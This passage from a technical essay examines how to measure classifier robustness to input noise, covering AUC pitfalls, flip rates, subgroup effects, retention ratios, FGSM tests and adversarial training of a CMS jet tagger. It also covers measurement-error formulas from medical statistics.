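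The AUC can't replace this measurement, as results in *A quantum-inspired spiking variational autoencoder for robust anomaly detection at the LHC* (Brand, Slabbert and colleagues, 2026) illustrate. The paper tests anomaly detectors, which learn what ordinary collisions look like and give high scores to unusual ones. One, the FSVAE, is a neural network whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, a classical measure of how far a collision is from the average ordinary one. On clean data their AUCs were almost equal, 0.877 and 0.879. At a false positive rate of 1%, they found similar shares of the unusual collisions, about 55% and 53%, but at 0.1% the FSVAE found about 31% and the Mahalanobis detector only 6%.

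### When every score shifts

In the earlier example, the negatives have a mean score of 0 and the positives a mean score of 2, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 63.9%. If noise raises every score by 0.5, the order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.921. But the false positive rate at that threshold rises to 12.6%, because negatives with clean scores above 1.145 now pass it.

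| | Clean | All scores up by 0.5 | All scores down by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| False positive rate at 1.645 | 5.0% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| True positive rate at 1.645 | 63.9% | 80.4% | 44.2% |

In a screening programme with 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, the classifier would find about 16 more cases after the upward shift and raise about 750 more false alarms. After the downward shift, it would miss about 20 cases that it found before. Noise with mean 0 can cause such shifts because a classifier may respond more strongly to noise in one direction than to the same amount in the other.

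Brown and colleagues found this pattern in the first part of their study, which tested anomaly detectors. They applied multiplicative noise to the particles' momenta, ten times at each noise level. As the noise grew, the AUCs stayed roughly constant while the scores moved further from their clean values. Brown and colleagues point out that these results are compatible, since the AUC stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores.

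They also conclude that the scores of their quantum models, which they simulated on ordinary computers, are more stable than those of the conventional ones. This is hard to judge for the anomaly detectors, because the models calculate their scores in different ways and the study measures the raw squared change without dividing by each model's usual spread of scores. A model whose scores cover a narrow range would look stable on this measure even if the noise changed their ranking.

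Shifts like this also happen outside simulations. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a model to find breast cancer in mammograms and chose its threshold using images from one make of scanner. On three other makes, the AUC held up but the balance between missed cancers and false alarms changed. At that threshold, Youden's index (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was only 0.295 on one of the new scanners. It rose to 0.651 after they adjusted the scores to match the distribution from the original scanner.

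This correction uses the same model and needs no diagnoses for the new images. About 250 patients' images from the new scanner were enough. The correction assumes that cancer is about as common among the new patients as among the old ones. If the new clinic sees more cancer, its scores should be higher, and matching the distributions would remove a real difference.

On the other two scanners, the correction hardly changed Youden's index (from 0.599 to 0.594, and from 0.644 to 0.640), although the balance of errors had shifted there as well. The true and false positive rates had risen or fallen together by similar amounts. It's therefore better to report both rates than to combine them into one number.

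### Flips that cancel out

Individual decisions can change even when both rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier scores 900 of 1,000 positives and 100 of 1,000 negatives above the threshold. Noise then swaps the scores of 80 high-scoring positives with those of 80 low-scoring positives, and does the same with 80 high-scoring and 80 low-scoring negatives. Each class still has the same set of scores, so the ROC curve, the AUC and both rates are unchanged. Yet 320 of the 2,000 inputs get a different decision, a flip rate of 16%. If the positives are patients with a disease, the classifier now misses 80 whom it detected before.

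Real noise won't swap scores this neatly, but something similar happens whenever a noisy instrument measures the same people twice. In the example with normal distributions, suppose each measurement adds an error with standard deviation 0.5 to the score. The expected AUC is 0.897 both times. With the threshold at 2, half the positives score above it in each measurement, but about 20% of the positives get opposite decisions from the two measurements.

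The flip rate counts both improvements and new errors, so the tester should report how many correct decisions became wrong and how many wrong ones became correct, separately for positives and negatives. The flip rate also depends on how many inputs have scores near the threshold, so a tester who plans to use several thresholds needs a flip rate for each.

Rank correlation measures the same kind of disorder without a threshold. Kendall's τ is the share of input pairs whose order stayed the same minus the share whose order changed. Brand and colleagues calculated it for small amounts of noise, apparently with σ = 0.05. For the FSVAE, τ was 0.48, so about 26% of pairs changed order, but its AUC at σ = 0.05 was 0.867, compared with 0.868 on clean data.

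The AUC did not reflect this reordering because it compares only pairs with one ordinary and one unusual collision, and the pairs that the noise corrected can offset those it reversed wrongly. The FSVAE also uses random numbers when scoring, so some of the reordering might have happened without any added noise.

### Subgroups

Because the AUC counts every positive equally, a group that makes up 2% of the positives has only a 2% weight. Suppose 1,000 X-rays show a disease, and 20 of them come from a portable machine. On clean images, the AUC is 0.95 both for these 20 and for the other 980. Noise then lowers the AUC for the 20 portable X-rays to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, but doesn't affect the others. The overall AUC is now 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.941. A reader who saw only this fall of 0.009 would probably conclude that the classifier copes well with noise.

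Testers can address this by calculating the AUC for each important subgroup, but in a small subgroup they will reliably detect only large failures. With 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard error of an AUC of 0.95 is about 0.034, so a tester would notice a fall to 0.5 but could easily miss a fall to 0.9.

PiML's *Robustness*, a worked example for a Python model-testing toolbox, adds noise to data on credit-card customers and plots performance on the worst 30% of samples. The plot can reveal a weak group that nobody thought to check. But every model has a worst 30%, and those samples may be there only by chance. The tester should look for a feature they share, then check whether the model also performs poorly on new samples with that feature.

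Brand and colleagues show that a pooled AUC can mislead even without added noise. Their main detector, the QSVAE, looked for signs of three hypothetical kinds of particle and had an overall AUC of 0.827. Its AUCs for the separate kinds were 0.991, 0.945 and 0.544, so the first two raised the overall figure even though the detector was close to guessing on the third.

### Stability through insensitivity

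A classifier that ignores its input is perfectly robust to noise. If it gives every input a score of 0.3, all pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.5 at any σ. Its flip rate and score displacement are both zero. Stability therefore counts in a classifier's favor only if the classifier also performs well on clean data. Levene and Harris make this point, and before testing their networks with noise, they checked that the networks were about as accurate on clean data as similar published ones.

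Partial insensitivity is harder to spot. If the tester adds noise to only some features, a classifier that relies on the others will look robust, and a high clean AUC doesn't rule this out. The tester can check for it by adding noise to one group of features at a time.

The second part of the study by Brown and colleagues contains an almost pure case of insensitivity. They trained several classifiers to recognise collisions that might have produced new particles, using seven features, and then applied multiplicative noise to the momentum features. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted features, had the smallest score displacement, and its AUC hardly changed. But its clean AUC was 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. Brown and colleagues say that its stability reflects, at least in part, how little its output depends on the features. With over 680,000 test inputs in each class,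 0.479 is too far below 0.5 to be chance, which suggests that something went wrong in training this classifier. Its stability is therefore weak evidence about linear classifiers in general.

The useful comparison is between two classifiers that worked about equally well on clean data, a small conventional neural network with an AUC of 0.743 and a simulated four-layer quantum classifier with an AUC of 0.755. The conventional network's AUC fell steadily as the noise grew. The quantum classifier's AUC held up under weak and moderate noise, then fell less than the conventional network's. The AUC of a simpler, one-layer quantum classifier stayed roughly constant throughout, but it started at only 0.655.

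One weakness is that some of the seven features are calculated from particle momenta, and Brown and colleagues didn't recalculate them after adding the noise. These features kept their clean values, so a classifier that relied mainly on them would have had an advantage.

### The retention ratio

Brand and colleagues (November 2026) summarise robustness as a retention ratio, AUC(σ)/AUC(0). They compare two models, the FSVAE and the QSVAE, which have the same structure but use different types of artificial neuron. The QSVAE's neuron is based on the equations for a single quantum bit, though both models run on ordinary computers. The researchers added noise to a compressed description of each collision rather than to the original measurements, and set σ in proportion to each feature's usual spread. At σ = 0.3, the QSVAE retained 95% of its noise-free AUC and the FSVAE about 80%.

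| Detector | σ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSVAE | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.823 | 0.816 | 0.788 |
| FSVAE | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.784 | 0.690 |

The FSVAE has the higher AUC up to at least σ = 0.1, and the QSVAE has the higher AUC from σ = 0.15. The right choice therefore depends on how noisy the real data will be, though the ratio alone would suggest choosing the QSVAE.

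The ratio also makes weak detectors look better than they are, as Brand and colleagues acknowledge. A detector whose AUC falls from 0.55 to 0.5 has lost all its ability, but its retention ratio is still 91%. In their tests, isotropic noise reduced the AUC of a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a collision by its distance from the most similar ordinary ones, to 0.501, yet its retention ratio was 0.57. The QSVAE retained 97% of its AUC on the kind of particle where it had been close to guessing even without noise, which was higher than its overall ratio.

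Subtracting 0.5 from both AUCs before dividing fixes most of this. The nearest-neighbour detector then keeps less than 1% of its advantage over guessing, while the FSVAE keeps 52% and the QSVAE keeps 87%. The ratio becomes unstable when the clean AUC is close to 0.5, so the tester should also report both AUCs.

The nearest-neighbour result also depended heavily on the shape of the noise. Brand and colleagues replaced the isotropic noise with noise of the same total power, spread across the features in proportion to their usual variation. The detector then retained 91% instead of 57%, which moved it from one of the least robust detectors to one of the most robust. Isotropic noise had put large errors into features that barely vary among ordinary collisions, so those collisions no longer resembled one another.

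### Testing for insensitivity

A small amount of noise changed the QSVAE's scores by 0.17 of their standard deviation on average, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for twelve related networks, including the FSVAE. Such a small change could mean that the QSVAE was barely using its inputs, so Brand and colleagues ran a control. They blended each unusual collision with a randomly chosen ordinary one, in steps from 0% to 100% ordinary, and left the ordinary test collisions unchanged. As the ordinary share rises, a detector that uses its input should lose its ability to tell the two groups apart, while one that ignores its input should give the same AUC throughout.

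The QSVAE's AUC fell from 0.830 to 0.5. When the blends were around 75% ordinary, it was below 0.5, meaning that they scored as more ordinary than real ordinary collisions. This is plausible because averaging two collisions tends to cancel their extreme values. Other detectors showed the same dip.

This control is too weak to support Brand and colleagues' claim that the QSVAE responds to the relevant physics and ignores only the noise. At 100%, both groups consist of ordinary collisions, so any detector would have an AUC of 0.5. The AUC of 0.830 on clean data already rules out a detector that ignores its input completely. The control can't rule out the more likely problem, that the QSVAE uses the obvious features of a collision and ignores fine detail.

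The QSVAE's result on the hardest kind of particle is some evidence for this. On clean data, its AUC for that particle was 0.544, compared with 0.657 for the FSVAE and 0.667 for a simple rule that uses only the most extreme number in the compressed description. The detail the QSVAE missed may be what noise destroys first, in which case its robustness and its weakness on this particle have the same cause.

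## A worked example: random noise and gradient steps on a jet tagger

A classifier can keep almost all of its AUC under random noise but lose much of it under another change of about the same size. Stein measured both on one jet tagger, using Gaussian noise for the first and FGSM for the second.

Each jet starts from a single quark or gluon, and the tagger looks for jets that start from a bottom quark. A bottom quark forms a particle that typically travels a few millimetres before it decays, so some tracks in its jet start away from the collision point. In a light jet, which comes from an up, down or strange quark or a gluon, most tracks start at the collision point. The tagger uses clues like this to score each jet, and bottom jets should score higher than light jets.

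Stein's tagger copies the design of DeepCSV, a tagger then widely used at CMS, a large detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Of its 67 standardised inputs, 13 describe the jet as a whole, 46 describe up to six of its tracks, and 8 describe the place where a particle inside the jet decayed. Five hidden layers of 100 nodes each turn the inputs into probabilities for bottom, charm and light jets. The score is P(bottom) / (P(bottom) + P(light)).

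Stein trained the tagger on 672 million simulated jets and tested it on another 187 million, including about 19 million bottom jets and 152 million light ones. With so many test jets, the standard error of the AUC is only about 0.00004, so even a change in the fourth decimal place is real for this trained model. The clean AUC was 0.9473, close to DeepCSV's 0.9503.

### Noise and FGSM at the same sizes

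FGSM replaces an input x with

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here J is the loss, y is the jet's true class, and the gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry. If the gradient for three features is (0.8, −0.02, 0.3) and ε = 0.01, the features change by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. The second feature moves as far as the first, although it affects the loss much less. For small ε, all three changes raise the loss, whereas random noise would raise it through some features and lower it through others. The formula uses y, so it works only on labelled jets, which here are simulated.

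| σ or ε | AUC with noise | Fall | AUC with FGSM | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9473 | – | 0.9473 | – |
| 0.005 | 0.9470 | 0.0003 | 0.9236 | 0.0237 |
| 0.01 | 0.9464 | 0.0009 | 0.8942 | 0.0531 |
| 0.05 | 0.9307 | 0.0166 | 0.6759 | 0.2714 |
| 0.1 | 0.9113 | 0.0360 | 0.5217 | 0.4256 |

At 0.01, FGSM lowered the AUC about 59 times as much as noise did. At 0.1 the ratio fell to about 12, partly because FGSM's AUC was already close to that of guessing. The last FGSM figure is slightly ambiguous. Stein explains that reversing the score turns an AUC below 0.5 into one above 0.5. If Stein did that here, the AUC before reversal was 0.4783.

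The small values are the most relevant to physics because CMS physicists routinely compare simulated features with real ones, and Stein expects those checks to catch distortions as large as 0.02. At 0.01 and below, the noise test suggests that little is wrong. Stein notes that the tagger's other uncertainties would hide a fall of 0.0009.

### In what sense the sizes are equal

Noise and an FGSM step have about the same total length when σ = ε. Neither test changes integer features or missing values, so at most 62 features change. For a jet with no missing values, an FGSM step with ε = 0.01 has length 0.01 × √62 = 0.079, and about 95% of noise draws with σ = 0.01 have a length between 0.065 and 0.092. Missing values shorten the noise and the step in the same proportion.

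The two methods differ more in how they change single features. FGSM moves each feature by exactly ε, while noise moves about 32% of them by more than σ and 5% by more than 2σ. Noise therefore makes the largest individual changes, but it does far less damage to the tagger's performance.

Unlike random noise, FGSM uses the model's gradients and the true class of each jet, and it tends to push jets of the same class in the same direction. One input measures how far a particle flew before decaying, relative to the measurement's uncertainty. FGSM moved many light jets towards larger values of this feature, which are typical of bottom jets. Noise moves jets in both directions, so it blurs the difference between the classes but doesn't reverse it.

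Stein also describes a closer comparison with FGSM, x + ε · sign(z), where z is drawn from a normal distribution for each feature. Every feature then moves by exactly ε, as in FGSM, but in a random direction. The results above use ordinary Gaussian noise. Anyone repeating the experiment could add this version with little extra work, so that differences in the sizes of the individual changes could not affect the comparison.

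### Longer training made the tagger more fragile

Stein saved the tagger after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and repeated both tests on the saved versions. The next table uses σ = ε = 0.01.

| Epoch | Clean AUC | AUC with noise | AUC with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9424 | 0.9423 | 0.9205 |
| 100 | 0.9468 | 0.9462 | 0.8993 |
| 200 | 0.9473 | 0.9464 | 0.8942 |

Between epochs 10 and 200, the drop in AUC caused by noise grew from 0.0001 to 0.0009, and the drop caused by FGSM grew from 0.022 to 0.053. The AUC with noise kept rising because the clean AUC improved by more than the drop from noise grew. A developer who watched only the clean and noisy AUCs would have seen both improve and concluded that more training was better, even though the AUC under FGSM was falling.

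Stronger noise partly revealed the loss of robustness. At σ = 0.02, the AUC on noisy inputs began to decline after about epoch 50, whereas under FGSM the tagger performed best after only about two epochs.

Perturbations that Stein calculated from the tagger at epoch 200 also lowered the AUC of earlier versions. The AUC fell to 0.9011 for the version from epoch 100, almost as low as with perturbations made for that version, and to 0.9266 for the one from epoch 10. Someone without access to a model's exact weights could therefore still cause most of this drop in AUC by using a similar model.

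### The adversarially trained version

Stein then trained a second tagger with the same design, replacing every training jet with its FGSM version at ε = 0.01. Stein recalculated the perturbations for each batch because the gradients change as the model learns. Each epoch took about one and a half times as long.

| σ or ε | AUC with noise | AUC with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9471 | 0.9471 |
| 0.005 | 0.9470 | 0.9420 |
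| 0.01 | 0.9470 | 0.9366 |
| 0.05 | 0.9440 | 0.8768 |
| 0.1 | 0.9323 | 0.7608 |

The new tagger's clean AUC was only 0.0002 below the ordinary tagger's. That gap is weak evidence of a difference between the training methods, because each tagger was trained only once and the AUC fluctuates slightly from epoch to epoch. FGSM with ε = 0.01 lowered the new tagger's AUC by 0.0105, a fifth of the ordinary tagger's drop.

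A noise test with σ = 0.01 would hardly have distinguished the two taggers, whose noisy AUCs were 0.9464 and 0.9470. Under FGSM they were 0.8942 and 0.9366. Stronger noise did favour the adversarially trained tagger. At σ = 0.1 it lost 0.0148 and the ordinary one lost 0.0360. (The thesis puts the first loss at less than 1%, but its own AUCs give 1.6%.)

Adversarial training can produce a model that only looks robust because its gradients no longer reliably point in damaging directions. To check for this, Stein gave the new tagger perturbations calculated from the ordinary one. The new tagger's AUC fell to 0.9388, a smaller drop than perturbations from its own gradients caused, so its gradients still pointed in more harmful directions. This is reassuring, but a stronger attack could still do more damage. Stein suggests projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps and recalculates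 the gradient after each.

Adversarial training probably produces the improvement by making the loss flatter around each jet, so that a small step in any direction raises it only slightly. In a 2023 follow-up to *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein took one random jet and varied its momentum and its angle to the beam over a grid of 250,000 combinations. The ordinary tagger's loss changed with both features, while the adversarially trained tagger's loss was higher overall but hardly changed with the angle. This fits the explanation, but the test covered only one jet and two features, and the training procedure had by design made those features less useful for telling the classes apart.

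### A second dataset and smaller changes

*Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* repeats the comparison on a public dataset of 11.5 million simulated jets from a different detector model. The tagger again has five hidden layers of 100 nodes, but takes 184 inputs. The 25% cap described earlier applies to each FGSM change. With ε = 0.05, the input distributions shown in the paper changed by no more than the 10–20% by which simulation and data usually disagree, so ordinary checks might not have caught the change.

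The AUC for bottom against light jets still fell from 0.946 to 0.883. At a false positive rate (mistagging rate) of 1%, the true positive rate (tagging efficiency) fell from 73% to 60%. A search for Higgs bosons that decay into two bottom quarks may need to tag both jets. If the two tags are independent, the share of these decays with both jets tagged falls from 53% to 36%, so the search loses about a third of the decays it would otherwise have kept.

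This fall in AUC is much smaller than the fall of 0.27 in the thesis at the same ε. The cap probably explains part of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these two results because the dataset and the inputs also changed.

The adversarially trained version had the same clean AUC of 0.946 and lost much less under FGSM. (The paper's figures at the start of the report are for telling charm jets from light ones, which is harder.)

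The paper also tests both versions with Gaussian noise, where adversarial training halved the fall in AUC. The noise had σ = 1 before the 25% cap, so the cap set the size of the change for many features. The result is a fair comparison of the two taggers because both were tested with the same kind of noise. It can't be set against the FGSM result at ε = 0.05 to compare noise with gradient steps, as the thesis does.

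Another test raises or lowers all the features together. Feature i shifts by 0.05 × sᵢ standard deviations, where sᵢ is a whole number from 1 to 5 that depends on how badly simulation and real data disagree on it. For example, if the ratio of real to simulated jets reaches 1.3 somewhere in the feature's distribution, sᵢ is 3 and the feature shifts by 0.15 standard deviations. The adversarially trained tagger again did better in both directions, though by less than under FGSM.

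Unlike independent noise, these shifts affect every jet in the same way, as a badly calibrated detector might, and they don't use the tagger's gradients. Their sizes are rough because a ratio of 1.3 can come from a small shift where the distribution is steep or a large one where it is flat, and because the values of sᵢ are assumed for features without published comparisons.

### Why the authors ran both kinds of test

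Stein et al. (2022) want a tagger that works on real jets after training on simulated ones. Faults in the simulation or the detector arise independently of the tagger, so they don't target the changes that would hurt it most. They write that such a fault can't act as a "demon", and they use random noise and uniform shifts as more typical cases. FGSM is useful because it gives an idea of how much performance could change while each input's distribution still looks normal.

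Neither test reproduces the real faults, as the paper makes clear. FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the original input, so it can overshoot or miss a more harmful change. When either test changes a track, it doesn't recalculate the jet-level features that depend on that track, so the altered jet may be physically inconsistent.

Stein concludes that the FGSM results give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the tagger's weakness. Real performance could fall further, because FGSM didn't change some inputs and isn't the strongest attack, or much less, because some of the changes were unphysical and real faults are unlikely to follow the gradients. The same caution applies to the good results of the adversarially trained tagger.

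### Adversarially trained taggers at CMS

Real collisions are a better test of whether adversarial training helps with real faults. In an appendix to the thesis, Stein compares the taggers' scores on simulated jets with their scores on jets that CMS recorded in 2017. For most scores and samples, the disagreement grew as training went on, and it was usually smaller for the adversarially trained tagger. In one sample, adding noise with σ = 0.01 to the simulated jets brought the ordinary tagger's scores closer to the real ones, while FGSM with ε = 0.01 overcorrected them. These were preliminary checks on taggers that Stein had not yet tuned.

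Stein (2022), in *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS*, applied the method to DeepJet, a newer CMS tagger with 613 inputs. Adversarial training lowered its clean AUC for bottom against light jets from 0.963 to 0.960, and raised its AUC under FGSM from 0.886 to 0.926. The clean AUC for charm against light jets fell further, from 0.774 to 0.763.

Stein then compared DeepJet's scores on real and simulated jets, without applying FGSM to either, using three scores on each of three samples rich in light, charm and bottom jets respectively. Agreement improved in seven of the nine cases. The disagreement in the bottom-against-light score shrank almost sixfold on the light sample, but by only 5% on the bottom sample. The two cases that got worse both involved the charm-against-bottom score. The one on the charm sample should not count as a failure, because agreement worsened there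 as a result of the tagger recognising real charm jets better than simulated ones.

This is better evidence than the FGSM results, since the differences between the real and simulated jets came from actual faults in the simulation. DeepJet's clean AUC barely fell, so the closer agreement didn't come from the model becoming insensitive to its inputs. Stein had used the same ε for all kinds of jet. This worked almost perfectly for light jets but less well for the others, so Stein suggested tuning ε separately for each kind.

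*A modern framework for jet tagger development* (2023) compares ordinary training with FGSM adversarial training for a Particle Transformer, a more modern network that uses attention to relate the particles in a jet. On CMS data from 2017, adversarial training again improved the agreement between data and simulation by a large margin.

CMS has since moved beyond FGSM. Stein's doctoral thesis, *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* (2024), introduces the Normed Gradient Method to particle physics. The method divides the gradient by its length instead of keeping only the signs, so the second feature in the three-feature example above would hardly move. The 2023 follow-up had already proposed a similar change. Stein describes the resulting tagger as the first adversarially robust algorithm in the official reconstruction software of a high-energy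 particle detector, and reports that it also outperformed earlier CMS taggers.

A later CMS tagger, the Unified Particle Transformer (UParT), also uses adversarial training. *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS* (2024) reports that, when identifying charm jets, UParT rejected both bottom and light jets better than earlier taggers. According to *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3* (2026), CMS uses its new taggers in the data-taking period that began in 2022. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (2026) calls UParT the experiment's best tagger for bottom and charm jets. These results show that a tagger with adversarial training can be CMS's best, but not that the training improves performance on clean data, because UParT's gains may come mainly from its newer design.

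## How AUC changes with noise scale

When the input noise for Stein's jet tagger increased tenfold, from σ = 0.01 to σ = 0.1, the loss of AUC increased fortyfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0360. When noise is small, AUC loss usually grows faster than the noise, and a simple formula explains why. The formula also implies that a small loss at one small σ is weak evidence of robustness, because almost any classifier would show a small loss there.

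### A linear score

The easiest case is a linear score, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Noise then changes the score by w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂ + … + wₙξₙ. This error has mean 0 and variance σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The error doesn't depend on the input, so it leaves the mean score of each class alone and adds σ²‖w‖² to each class's variance. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the AUC is

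AUC(σ) = Φ(Δ / √(s₀² + s₁² + 2σ²‖w‖²)).

Here Δ is the gap between the class means, and s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of the clean scores for the negatives and positives.

In this example, two features have weights 3 and 4, so ‖w‖ = 5. The clean scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the class means are 2 apart, as in the earlier examples.

| σ | Standard deviation of the score error | AUC | Loss |
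|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.921 | – |
| 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.920 | 0.0016 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.915 | 0.0064 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.080 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.736 | 0.185 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.634 | 0.287 |

At first, each doubling of σ roughly quadruples the loss in AUC. AUC falls fastest at σ = 0.2, where the noise has as much variance as the clean scores, and then slowly approaches 0.5.

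*HalluTracer* (2026) uses the noise-free version of this formula to study a way of predicting whether a language model's answer will be true, and notes that only the scores need to be normal. The features can have other distributions and can depend on one another. If there are many features, the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian either, because a weighted sum of many independent errors is usually close to normal. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) give the conditions for this in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*.

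### Why the curve starts flat

Let d = Δ/√(s₀² + s₁²), which determines the clean AUC, and let R be the ratio of the added variance to the original variance, 2σ²‖w‖²/(s₀² + s₁²). The formula becomes AUC(σ) = Φ(d/√(1 + R)). For small R, 1/√(1 + R) is close to 1 − R/2, so

AUC(σ) ≈ Φ(d) − ½ · d · φ(d) · R,

where φ is the normal density, the slope of Φ. Since R is proportional to σ², so is the loss. Halving the noise quarters it.

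The factor d · φ(d) makes the loss in AUC depend on how hard the task is. If noise raises the variance of the scores by 1%, the AUC falls by 0.0012 when the clean AUC is 0.84 but by only 0.0003 when it is 0.99. R is a fairer basis for comparison, because a classifier with an easier task can lose less AUC even though the noise disturbs its scores just as much.

The AUC curve starts flat even when the score is not linear. Any noise vector ξ is as likely as its opposite, −ξ, so replacing σ with −σ would change nothing. The curve is therefore symmetric around σ = 0, and a smooth symmetric curve must be level there. A gradient step has no such symmetry, so its damage starts in proportion to ε. The QSVAE, the anomaly detector described earlier, is far from linear, and it lost 0.001, 0.004 and 0.014 of its AUC at σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, so the loss roughly quadrupled each time σ doubled. At σ = 0.3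 it lost 0.042, somewhat more than the 0.032 expected from quadratic growth.

The rule can fail when both the score and the data have sharp edges. Suppose the negatives are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the positives between 0 and 1, and the classifier's score jumps from 0 to 1 just above 0, as a decision tree's score can. The clean AUC is 1. Small noise pushes a share of about 0.4σ of each class across the edge, so the AUC falls by about 0.4σ, and halving the noise only halves the loss.

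*ScoreShield* (2026) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to similarity scores to protect privacy, and proves that the AUC changes by at most an amount proportional to σ as long as the scores don't concentrate at single values. For a smooth score and small σ, the actual loss in AUC is far below this bound.

### The same problem in medical tests

Medical statisticians worked out much of this before deep learning, because blood tests and other measurements contain errors too. Coffin and Sukhatme (1996), in *A Parametric Approach to Measurement Errors in Receiver Operating Characteristic Studies*, showed that such errors bias the AUC downwards, and derived corrections for normal and exponential models. Faraggi (2000), in *The effect of random measurement error on receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves*, assumed normal distributions with equal variances and described the error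 by R, the ratio of the variance within a person to the variance between people. The formula above is Faraggi's exact relation between the true and observed AUC. Faraggi also found that a confidence interval that ignores the error can contain the true AUC much less often than it should.

Tests often combine several measurements into a linear score, the case derived here. *Estimating the AUC of the MROC curve*, by Siva, Vishnu Vardhan and Kamath, extends Coffin and Sukhatme's correction to such scores and obtains the same leading term, ½ · d · φ(d) · R. In one simulation with 500 people per class, errors lowered the AUC from 0.924 to 0.868, and the correction raised it to 0.923. With 25 people per class, the correction overshot to 0.937. Some of the paper's mean squared errors are smaller than the squared bias, which is impossible, so the algebra supports the formula better than these simulations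 do.

The statisticians want to remove the effect of errors, so they read the curve in the opposite direction from a noise tester, who adds errors. To remove that effect, they need to know R. *Measuring the effectiveness of diagnostic markers in the presence of measurement error* (Reiser, 2000) estimates it from repeated measurements of the same people. A noise tester's test inputs also contain sensor errors before any noise is added, so the "clean" AUC is already lower than it would be without them.

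The assumption of normality matters more when the errors are large. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2017), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, simulated a test with a true AUC of 0.760. When all distributions were normal, errors lowered the average AUC by 0.042, as the formula predicts for R = 0.5, and Reiser's correction removed the bias. When the true values had a skewed (log-normal) distribution, errors lowered the AUC by 0.104, and Reiser's correction still left it 0.074 too low. Rosner and colleagues' correction, which first transforms the values to make them closer to normal, left a bias of only 0.002.

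Noise on a network's inputs is harder to analyse than noise on a score. In the medical models above, the error usually has mean 0 and the same spread for everyone in a class. A network can turn the same input noise into a large score error for one input and a tiny one for another, and the score error may not have mean 0. *Measurement Error and Confidence Intervals for ROC Curves* (Tosteson, Buonaccorsi and colleagues, 2005) allows for errors that aren't normal, but derives corrections for true and false positive rates and not for the AUC. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) studies a case closer to the noise test, in which a model stays the same but a new clinic measures its inputs differently, for example with another manufacturer's equipment.

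### The formula on the jet tagger

Stein didn't fit a curve to the tagger's AUCs, so this calculation is new. The clean AUC of 0.9473 gives d = 1.619. The AUC of 0.9464 at σ = 0.01 then requires R = 0.010, or about 100σ² in general, so noise with σ = 0.1 should double the variance of the scores.

| σ | Measured AUC | Formula with R = 100σ² | Two groups of pairs (see below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
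| 0.01 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| 0.05 | 0.931 | 0.926 | 0.931 |
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.911 |

The formula is fairly accurate at σ = 0.05 but predicts twice the measured loss in AUC at σ = 0.1. Rounding in the published AUCs can't explain this error. The rounded values are consistent with R between about 90σ² and 115σ², which gives predicted AUCs from 0.865 to 0.879 at σ = 0.1.

The gap depends on differences between jets. Jets with missing values receive noise on fewer features, and the network may also be much more sensitive to some jets than to others, even when they receive the same noise. The features that Stein left free of noise don't explain the gap on their own. If the same features were free of noise in every jet, a linear score would have a smaller ‖w‖, and the fit at σ = 0.01 already allows for this.

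Differences in sensitivity between jets bend the predicted curve toward the measured values. The most sensitive jets cause most of the drop in AUC at small σ. As σ grows, their scores become nearly random, so more noise lowers the AUC only slightly further, while the other jets' scores are still reliable. The last column of the table assumes that noise affects only one sixth of the pairs of jets, with R = 600σ² for those pairs, and that the affected and unaffected pairs have the same clean AUC. The resulting predictions match every measured value to three decimals.

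The match doesn't prove that the tagger works this way, because two adjustable numbers had to fit only three measurements and other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. For example, Stein found that noise at σ = 0.02 ruins the track feature. The feature then carries little information, so raising σ to 0.1 can't do much further damage.

The formula fits the adversarially trained tagger better. Its AUC of 0.9440 at σ = 0.05 gives R = 14σ², about a seventh of the ordinary tagger's value. The predicted AUC at σ = 0.1 is then 0.935, and Stein measured 0.932. This is consistent with adversarial training having made the network smoother.

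Other models lose more AUC than the formula predicts. For the FSVAE, the other anomaly detector compared earlier, the formula fitted at σ = 0.1 predicts an AUC of 0.75 at σ = 0.3, but the measured value was 0.69. A tester can usually scale a measured loss down to smaller noise but should measure the effect of larger noise directly.

### Sudden falls in nonlinear networks

Over short distances, even a deep network's score is nearly linear, and its gradient g, the score's slope in each feature, acts as the weights. Han and colleagues use this approximation to estimate the chance that noise leaves a prediction unchanged. With two classes, the estimate is Φ(m/(σ‖g‖)), where the margin m is the predicted class's output minus the other class's.

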